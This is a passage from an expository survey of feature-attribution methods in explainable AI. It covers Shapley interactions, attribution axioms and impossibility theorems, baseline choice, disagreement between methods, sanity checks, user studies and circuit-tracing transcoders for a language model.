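Each feature contributes 1/2 by itself in the average, but neither contributes anything without the other in the product, and the attributions don't show this. Gradient times input has the same problem, since it gives 1 and 1 for both x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂.

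One can detect such an interaction by taking the output with both features, subtracting the output with each one alone, and adding the output with neither. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 for the average. With more features, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets of other features that might be present. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) uses this index to split each feature's Shapley value into a main effect and half of each pairwise interaction involving that feature. Each feature's Shapley value of 1/2 comes entirely from the interaction in the product and entirely from the main effect in the average.

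A negative interaction often indicates redundancy, according to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026). For example, the two sentences in the discussion of ContextCite contained the same fact, and the score was 4 with either or both and 0 with neither, so their interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction can also mean that one feature switches off another. In x₁(1 − x₂), setting x₂ to 1 cancels the effect of x₁, and the interaction at (1, 1) is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. If the features were redundant instead, with either or both raising the output from 0 to 1, the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether two features are redundant or one switches off the other.

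Interactions also take a lot of computation. With thirty features, calculating the interaction for each pair involves about 268 million sets of the other 28. *TN-SHAP-G* and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) avoid most of this work by using a function that is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. A program can then calculate the average over all those sets from a polynomial, which it can determine from 29 points. If the function is a surrogate for the model, the interactions are only as faithful to the model as the surrogate is.

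### Completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have two properties that researchers often treat as axioms, or requirements for any good attribution method.

**Completeness** means the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and at the baseline x′. If the baseline is a whole data set, the average output over that data set replaces f(x′).

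**Linearity** means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) needs this only for additive models such as the credit scorecard, where it means that each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's curve.

Completeness is useful when the size of the prediction matters. If a customer pays £200 more for insurance than a reference customer, an explanation that accounts for only £120 leaves £80 unexplained. Linearity suits models that average other models. When a forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions.

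Sundararajan and colleagues also turned to axioms because they didn't trust the available tests. When altering the pixels a method had picked out lowered the score, they couldn't tell whether those pixels were important or the network had never seen such an unnatural image. With axioms, they could instead prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundberg and Lee presented a similar theorem that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, including completeness.

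These theorems prove less than they seem to. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample to the second, a method that always credits the features in the same fixed order. It satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but when a model multiplies features together, it credits the whole product to the last one, so the theorem must also require that features be treated equally. Even then, the theorem applies only after someone has decided what removing a feature means, and each decision leads to different Shapley values.

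Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms are too restrictive. Any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives unused features nothing, must produce attributions equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small when the function is nearly linear. If the function has only one feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to be f(x) − f(x′).

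### Why the sign can mislead

Suppose x is the amount of fertiliser on a field and the crop is f(x) = x(1 − x), so a little fertiliser helps and too much does harm. At x = 0.75 the crop is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and without fertiliser it is 0. With a baseline of 0, every complete method therefore gives fertiliser an attribution of +0.1875. But the slope at this point is 1 − 2x = −0.5, and raising x to 0.8 would lower the crop to 0.16.

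Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no cleverer reading of the attributions can solve this problem in general. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature near its current value. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to them. Let p be the chance that the rule correctly identifies a rising model and q the chance that it correctly identifies a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For any method that is complete and linear, and for any rule,

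p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2, which also adds up to 1, so the rule has no advantage over guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, at least part of the baseline has to lie outside the range the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a set of training cases. Second, the possible models have to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

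The proof builds two models with opposite behaviour and identical attributions. With a single baseline, f(x) − f(x′) depends on the function's values at two points and not on its slope at either. The function can therefore rise or fall near x, and we can bend it farther from x to produce any attribution we choose. In the fertiliser example, the function x/4, which rises everywhere, also gives +0.1875 at 0.75, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell which function produced it.

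This worst-case result doesn't mean that attributions mislead half the time on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for one simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random value of a. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. The gradient, the simplest method, is guaranteed to avoid this problem for small enough changes, while the more elaborate methods are not.

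### Eight data sets and a direct test

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on real data. Five of the data sets were tables about wines, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone (a kind of sea snail). The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test cases. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of a test case, with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range.

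One task was to say whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to identify features to which the output was especially sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs) sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

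The failure on the first task may come partly from how the test used the attributions, treating higher ones as stronger evidence for raising the feature. For a linear model, SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), so a helpful feature gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. Dividing by the difference from the average would recover the weight and the right advice. This could also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which no value lies below, than when it was zero, the average in the rescaled tables. The theorem doesn't depend on how the test used the attributions, because it covers every rule for using them.

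The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what question to answer and then run the model on altered inputs. In the fertiliser example, running the model at 0.75 and 0.8 is enough to show that a little more fertiliser would do harm. Checking whether a model depends on a feature at all can take more runs, since the feature may affect the output only at certain values.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model depends on ten pixels that might contain a watermark. They look for a change of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%, and assume that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs of the model would then detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Under the same assumptions, a single feature would need only five runs by their formula. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of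 features that have to vary together, so the direct test works best for questions about a few features.

### When a baseline is the right comparison

The main defence of these methods is that they measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline, not the effect of a tiny change. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution "global" and the second "local", though both concern a single prediction. In their investment example, an investor would use the slopes to decide where to put the next pound and the products to explain where the capital came from. Likewise, the fertiliser's +0.1875 correctly describes what the field gained compared with having no fertiliser.

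Asking how much each input contributed to the difference between a prediction and a reference is right when somebody has a definite comparison in mind, such as an insurance customer who wants to know why their premium is £200 above the reference. To explain why an output is unusual, Janzing and colleagues recommend comparing it with the average. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on age and anything else the applicant can't change. Those features then get no credit, and the whole difference is attributed to features such as education. The applicant should still run the model with the proposed change before acting on the result.

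It is the wrong question for deciding what to change, or for showing that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. This doesn't follow, as the fertiliser function shows. At x = 1 the crop is 0, the same as at the baseline, so the attribution is 0, but halving the fertiliser would produce the largest possible crop.

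### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. At x = 0.75, fertiliser gets +0.1875 if the baseline is no fertiliser, but −0.0625 if the baseline is the ideal amount, 0.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes having to name a baseline as an advantage, because it makes the question explicit.

An input of all zeros is a common baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a table codes women as 1 and men as 0, gender can get credit only in predictions about women, and swapping the codes reverses this. Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel zero credit when the baseline is a black image, even if the object in the picture is black.

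Language models raise the same problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied learned features that are zero about 87% of the time. With a baseline of zero, gradient-based methods could never credit the absence of a concept, so the study used the average of 100 training examples as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

An average baseline avoids the coding problem but may describe something that never occurs, such as a person who is 30% a smoker. Another option, one of several that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, is to calculate attributions for many real baselines and average the results. The explanation then depends less on any one baseline, but the comparison is harder to put into words.

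*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 photographs. The scores below come from tests that add and remove the pixels with the highest attributions, and higher is better:

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | 0.304 | 0.314 |

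Replacing a baseline of zeros with a blurred copy of the photograph almost doubled the score of Integrated Gradients. The spectral version, which takes a different path from the baseline to the photograph, was much less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Even so, the baselines aren't interchangeable, because comparing a photograph with a blurred copy measures something different from comparing it with a blank image. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) notes that the maps from two baselines may not even be correlated, and recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) extends this advice to a ten-item checklist of the assumptions behind an attribution, including what it means for a feature to be absent.

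## Why explanations disagree and how well they hold up in tests

A bank that runs two explanation methods on the same refused loan may get two different lists of reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

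They judged disagreement mainly by the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. Almost nobody compared the numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into scores. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features that are also in the same position in both. If one method ranks the top three features as prior offences, age and charge, and another ranks them as prior offences, charge and sex, the feature agreement is 2/3 and the rank agreement is 1/3.

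Researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on slopes: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 defendants to predict the risk group COMPAS had assigned them. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

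Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers counted the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share about 3.6 features on average, a score of 0.71, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that the explanations agree.

The disagreements also followed a pattern. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. One would expect this, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also account for how large each feature is.

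On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both used superpixels, shared 95% of their top superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize.

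Later results are more mixed and suggest that methods can agree, though users can't count on it. *CID* (2025) found that SHAP, LIME and DiCE (which looks for small changes that would reverse a decision) mostly picked the same top four features on its data.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose which one to rely on, they picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%.

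About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The often-repeated figure that 86% of practitioners settle disagreements arbitrarily or not at all comes from this small group.

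### Noise and rounding

Some disagreement is due to chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP five times on each test case and counted the cases in which the runs did not all give the same top feature. The top feature changed in a substantial share of cases on one credit data set and less often on two smaller data sets. Comparing each case with more reference cases could make the runs agree better, but agreement did not improve steadily as reference cases were added.

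Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations varied between runs for 120 people in census data, using a random forest that predicted who had a high income. LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as Kernel SHAP's.

Patel then rounded people's ages before passing them to the same forest. With three age groups of equal width, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its own noise under all six ways of rounding, but LIME's did under only two. Depending on the rounding, 45–94% of people had a large change in their SHAP attribution while their predicted class stayed the same.

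The order of the features hardly changed, though, and the top three were typically the same. Someone who reads only the ranking would therefore notice nothing, but the size of the age effect might be misleading. Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding the ages is exactly the same as explaining a person of the rounded age against reference cases with rounded ages, so the explanation changes because it is based on a slightly different comparison.

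### Eight methods, one recipe

The same idea accounts for much of the disagreement between methods. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the black box near one input, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood, meaning how they alter the input, and the loss, which measures how badly the formula fits. Some methods match the formula to the model's outputs, and others match it to the model's slopes.

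| Method | How it alters the input | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise to the features | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to the features | Slopes |
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Scales the input by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
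| LIME | Switches parts off, giving copies close to the original more weight | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches parts off, using the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Tests the effect of one part at a time | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The table assumes a baseline of zero.

The flat network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how this works at x = 2. The gradient looks only at inputs very close to 2, where the slope is 0, so the best weight is 0. Integrated Gradients looks at inputs all the way from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for half of these and 0 for the other half, so the best single weight w minimises

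½(1 − w)² + ½(0 − w)².

Here w = ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore disagree about whether x matters, although both fit the same function correctly.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

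Take f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and measure the error as the absolute difference between the outputs of f and the explanation. The best straight line is the constant ½, which is off by ½ at −1, 0 and 1, so d = ½. The flat line at 0 is a nearly perfect explanation for small changes around 0, but it is off by 1 at x = 1.

The proof uses the fact that no linear formula has a worst-case error smaller than d. Every explanation therefore has an error of at least d on some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. The theorem doesn't establish how far away this neighbourhood is or whether it would matter to anyone. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

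Han and colleagues use that special case to compare methods. When the black box is a linear formula, a good method should recover that formula. Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment showed that LIME's default version for tables fails this test. Han and colleagues trace such failures to a mismatch between the surrogate's inputs, which are ones and zeros, and the model's, which are continuous. They also point out that LIME programs don't usually set aside some altered copies to test the surrogate, so it may simply have memorised the copies it was fitted to.

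The framework leaves the choice of neighbourhood to the user. A borrower who could raise her income by £500 needs a formula that fits small changes, while an insurer comparing a customer with a reference customer needs one that covers the whole distance between them. The framework also leaves out some well-known methods such as DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, so it can't account for every disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative only when they share the same settings, such as the baseline and the way of altering inputs. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. *GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions of the input space in which explanations agree. It traces disagreement to interactions between features and to how a method fills in missing ones. Even a feature that only adds 2x₄ to the output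 can get different attributions if it is correlated with another feature and one method fills in missing features with matching draws while the other uses random draws.

Another proposal, from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. This would give users fewer contradictory explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so greater agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are more faithful to the model.

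### When the model changes

Explanations can also disagree because they describe different models, even when those models make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations, mainly from SHAP, for pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In the paper's example, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the top feature is prior convictions (38%) for the trees and age (42%) for the regression.

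Two models can reach the same answer from quite different scores, and SHAP divides up the score, so their explanations can differ without either being wrong. Explanations agreed much more between models of the same type than between trees and linear models, which can't represent interactions between features.

Explanations may disagree little on simple data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models of wine quality that were about equally accurate, and LIME gave practically the same top feature for all of them in every test case. With SHAP, the top feature differed between models in roughly 10–12% of comparisons.

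Correlated features make this kind of disagreement unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers rankings of features by their overall importance and asks for three things:

- The ranking is faithful if it follows the order of importance in the model it describes.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

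With the two blood tests that always give the same result, one training run could produce the model 2t₁ and another 2t₂. A complete ranking has to put one test above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. Ranking t₁ first is unfaithful to the second model, which uses only t₂, and ranking t₂ first is unfaithful to the first model.

The general proof is just as short, and the authors checked it in the proof language Lean. It assumes only that different training runs can rank two features in opposite orders. Exact copies like the two blood tests are rare, but in a survey of 77 public data sets, retraining the model changed the rankings in 68% of them.

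In boosted trees, the change often begins with the first tree. When it happens to pick one of two similar features, it uses most of the information they share, so later trees gain less from the other. A simple theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the trees will use the feature picked first about 5.3 times as often as the other. In experiments, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A random forest grows its trees independently, so these chance choices tend to cancel out.

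The suggested remedy is to train many models and average their SHAP values. With 25 or more models, the order of two features changed less than 1% of the time. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. The ranking also describes a family of models instead of the one a bank uses.

How much the theorem matters depends on what the ranking is for. A refused loan applicant needs a ranking only for the model used in her case, and that ranking can be faithful and complete. She doesn't need it to stay the same if the bank trains a new model. Stability matters to someone who wants to learn which facts about borrowers predict default, because the answer shouldn't depend on the random seed used in training.

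### Mistaking the model for the world

Many researchers use explanations to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the outcome itself, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54% for the rest.

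To see how often this goes wrong, the researchers created 81 data sets from known formulas, trained an accurate model on each, and compared the explanations with the formulas. For SHAP, they checked whether a feature's attribution rose and fell with the true outcome as the feature changed. This is a fairer test than reading the sign of a single attribution. In the fertiliser example, both attributions are positive, but the attribution falls from 0.1875 to 0.16 as the amount rises from 0.75 to 0.8, which correctly shows that more fertiliser does harm.

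Both methods did well on average, but in the worst cases SHAP's ranking of the features had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true one, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time. This happened even with accurate models. On one data set, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across ten models whose accuracy differed by at most three percentage points.

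Correlation between features did the most damage. Averaging explanations over several models helped somewhat but did not remove the bad cases.

When equally accurate models had similar SHAP rankings, those rankings were usually close to the truth; the correlation between similarity and closeness to the truth was 0.79. Similarity between the models' predictions was barely correlated with how close the rankings were to the truth (0.09). A researcher can therefore train several good models and distrust the explanation if their rankings differ. Even when the rankings agree, the paper recommends using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

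### Scrambling the network's weights

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for real models, so researchers look for cases where they know at least part of the answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the modest requirement that an explanation should change when someone replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, since this erases what the network learned.

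"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing.

Maps from the gradient changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method works like the gradient but sets negative slopes to zero as it passes them back through each ReLU, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. A theoretical analysis that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that the maps barely change because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

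Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. After the researchers had scrambled many layers, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions became random almost at once. Attributions of 5, −3 and 1, for example, rank the same by size as −5, 3 and −1, although every effect is reversed. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the image remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. A person who sees a map without signs could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

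In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks had learned nothing about the shapes of digits and could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible strokes. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network, also produced maps much like those of some explanation methods.

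Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the results were partly due to the choice of images. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map should highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do so too. Similar maps would then be weak evidence about the method.

Researchers designed tasks with a known right answer. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Saliency maps of untrained networks highlighted both halves. After training, the maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. The same happened when a digit shared its image with a rectangle or a circle.

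The evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about, although here the right answer was known. It shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The earlier result still holds that on ordinary photographs the method can give nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test is not enough to show which method is better.

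*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with other measures. Every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation produced different maps when the network's weights were randomised, though the results also depended on how the researchers randomised the weights.

### Removing features and retraining

Another common test deletes the features with the highest attributions and measures how much worse the model does. A large drop may occur only because the network wasn't trained on images with greyed-out patches. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted similar deletion tests for this reason.

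Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google dealt with this in 2018 with a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from every image in the training and test sets, then trains a new network on the damaged images. If the pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate.

A network that classified about 77% of intact photographs correctly still reached about 64% after the researchers deleted 90% of the pixels at random and retrained it. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than random deletion did, and often less. Some methods that average over many noisy copies of the image were better at identifying important pixels.

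ROAR tests something slightly different from faithfulness, because retraining produces a new model. If the original model is 2t₁ and the two blood tests always have the same value, deleting t₁ does not reduce accuracy, since the new model will use t₂. ROAR would give t₁ no importance, although it was the only feature the original model used. The method also needs access to the training process, which, as Krishna and colleagues note, users of a company's model often lack.

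Yao Rong and colleagues also found in 2022 that the shape of the deleted area can itself give away the answer, as when the hole is shaped like a dog. They filled the holes with noisy averages of the surrounding pixels, which made the holes hard to detect. Different versions of the test then ranked the methods more consistently. The test also no longer required retraining, which cut computing time by up to 99%. So the ranking of methods in the original experiments partly reflected how the researchers had deleted the pixels.

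### Planted cues

Researchers can also build a fault into a model and see whether the explanations reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background. In 2020 Adebayo and others trained networks on images in which each dog breed always appeared against a particular background. The explanation methods they tested revealed the dependence on the background but did not reliably identify mislabeled training examples.

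In those experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods work when the user doesn't. They planted cues such as a small text tag, a stripe or a slight blur in photographs and medical X-rays, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The methods were ineffective at finding cues the user did not already suspect, especially the blur, which has no location for a map to highlight. Some maps also pointed to a cue in networks that didn't use it.

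Explanations therefore work better for checking a specific suspicion than for finding out whether anything is wrong. Auditors also have reason to be careful because people can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations look harmless.

### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. One way to test whether an explanation helps is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran such a test in 2020 with about 30 students, who gave more than 2,100 answers about models for text and tables. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, only LIME clearly helped the students predict the model's output, and only on tables. A method that displayed similar examples helped them predict how changing the input would affect the output. The students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped.

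Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied linear models, which need no separate explanation, in experiments where 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output. But even though a model's weights describe it accurately, people who could see them were worse at noticing when the model made a serious mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at.

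In the 2020 study of dog breeds, 54 people acted as testers deciding whether a network was ready to sell. They had both its predictions and its attribution maps but relied mainly on the predictions, and they generally failed to identify faulty networks from the maps. Ribeiro and colleagues got a better result with snow, which is easier to spot.

The most practical test of explanations is whether they help people make better decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2021 with 1,626 online workers, who judged product reviews or answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

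Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 others. They found that many trusted the charts from explanation tools without understanding what the charts measured.

These studies cover only a few tasks and don't rule out that better explanations could help. They do show that a user's confidence is a poor measure of an explanation's value. A company that wants to use explanations to catch errors has to test whether its staff catch more errors with them.

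### Whether a simplified account can be true enough

Rudin raises an objection that would apply however much these methods improved. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because it would be a readable model with the same outputs. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the user doesn't know which. TREPAN's tree for heart disease, for example, disagreed with the network it was meant to explain about some patients.

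OpenBox's formulas match the network exactly, but the full collection of formulas is no easier to read than the network.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls a related argument the rationalization objection. A surrogate computes something different from the black box and doesn't always give the same answer. Critics conclude that it offers an invented justification, like the reasons people sometimes make up for what they have already done, and so gives the reader only a false sense of understanding.

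Fleisher accepts both facts about surrogates but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn a great deal from false models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law better understands why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Biologists have also used a model with an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

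According to Fleisher, deliberate falsehoods of this kind make a model simple enough to use, show what can be ignored, and draw attention to one pattern among many. LIME does something similar when it replaces a network with a short formula and greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference.

This is a good answer to the claim that an unfaithful explanation can never give understanding, but it is less helpful to someone trying to understand a particular explanation. Physicists know when the gas law works and roughly how far off it will be elsewhere, whereas a user of LIME often doesn't know how wide the neighbourhood was or how well the surrogate fitted.

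The greyed-out areas need the same caution. When a physicist leaves out the attraction between molecules, other physicists know that it exists and is small under those conditions, but LIME may leave out part of an image because the user asked for only ten parts. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test, LIME gave a coefficient of zero to a feature that mattered as much as any other. Fleisher agrees that a model has to predict well as well as be simple, since anyone can make up a simple false model.

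Rudin's dilemma is also strongest against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be true without copying the model. In the two-neuron network, raising x₁ from 0.8 to 1.0 while x₂ stays at 0.1 raises the output from 1.4 to 1.5, and anyone can check this by running the network twice. For a refused loan, Fleisher holds that the stated reason must be the one that actually caused the refusal. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, it can at least rerun the model with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.

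## Replacing parts of a language model with readable components

Rerunning a model on a changed input shows whether a fact affected the answer, but not how the model used it. This matters a lot for language models, which often use intermediate steps that aren't in the prompt. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A method that deletes words, as ContextCite deletes sentences, would probably give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas". But a model that first infers that Dallas is in Texas could get the same scores as one that has memorised "Austin" as the word to produce here, because the step "Texas" isn't in the prompt and so can't be scored.

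To find such steps, researchers train readable surrogates to replace the layers that are hardest to follow, and they leave the rest of the model in place.

### A sparse substitute for the neurons

A language model has attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers contain the neurons and work on one token at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the attention layers and trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to replace the feed-forward layers.

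The substitute has millions of units, or learned features. Each one works much like a ReLU neuron that reads one layer, but it becomes active only above a threshold and then contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ (substitute's output − real layer's output)² + λ Σ tanh(c × w × a).

The first sum runs over the layers. In the second, a is the value of a learned feature, w is the size of its output weights and c is a constant. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active learned feature adds about λ to the total, however strong it is. CORELS adds a penalty for each rule in much the same way. If λ is 0.01, 40 active learned features with an error of 0.9 give a total of about 1.3, while 100 with an error of 0.5 give about 1.5. Training minimizes this total, so it would produce the first description, which is shorter but less accurate.

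The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model had 10 million learned features, but only 88 were active for an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 30 million and 235. To label a learned feature, researchers read passages in which it is active and look at which next words it makes more likely. For example, one feature might be active on the word "digital", and another might make the answer "DAG" more likely.

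These short descriptions lose information. On the researchers' scale, the substitute's error was 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Haiku. With the substitute in place of its feed-forward layers, the test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

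### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

To remove the remaining error, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute separately for each prompt they study:

1. They hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, as Golden does for his linear maps.
2. At each layer and token, they subtract the substitute's output from the real layer's output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.

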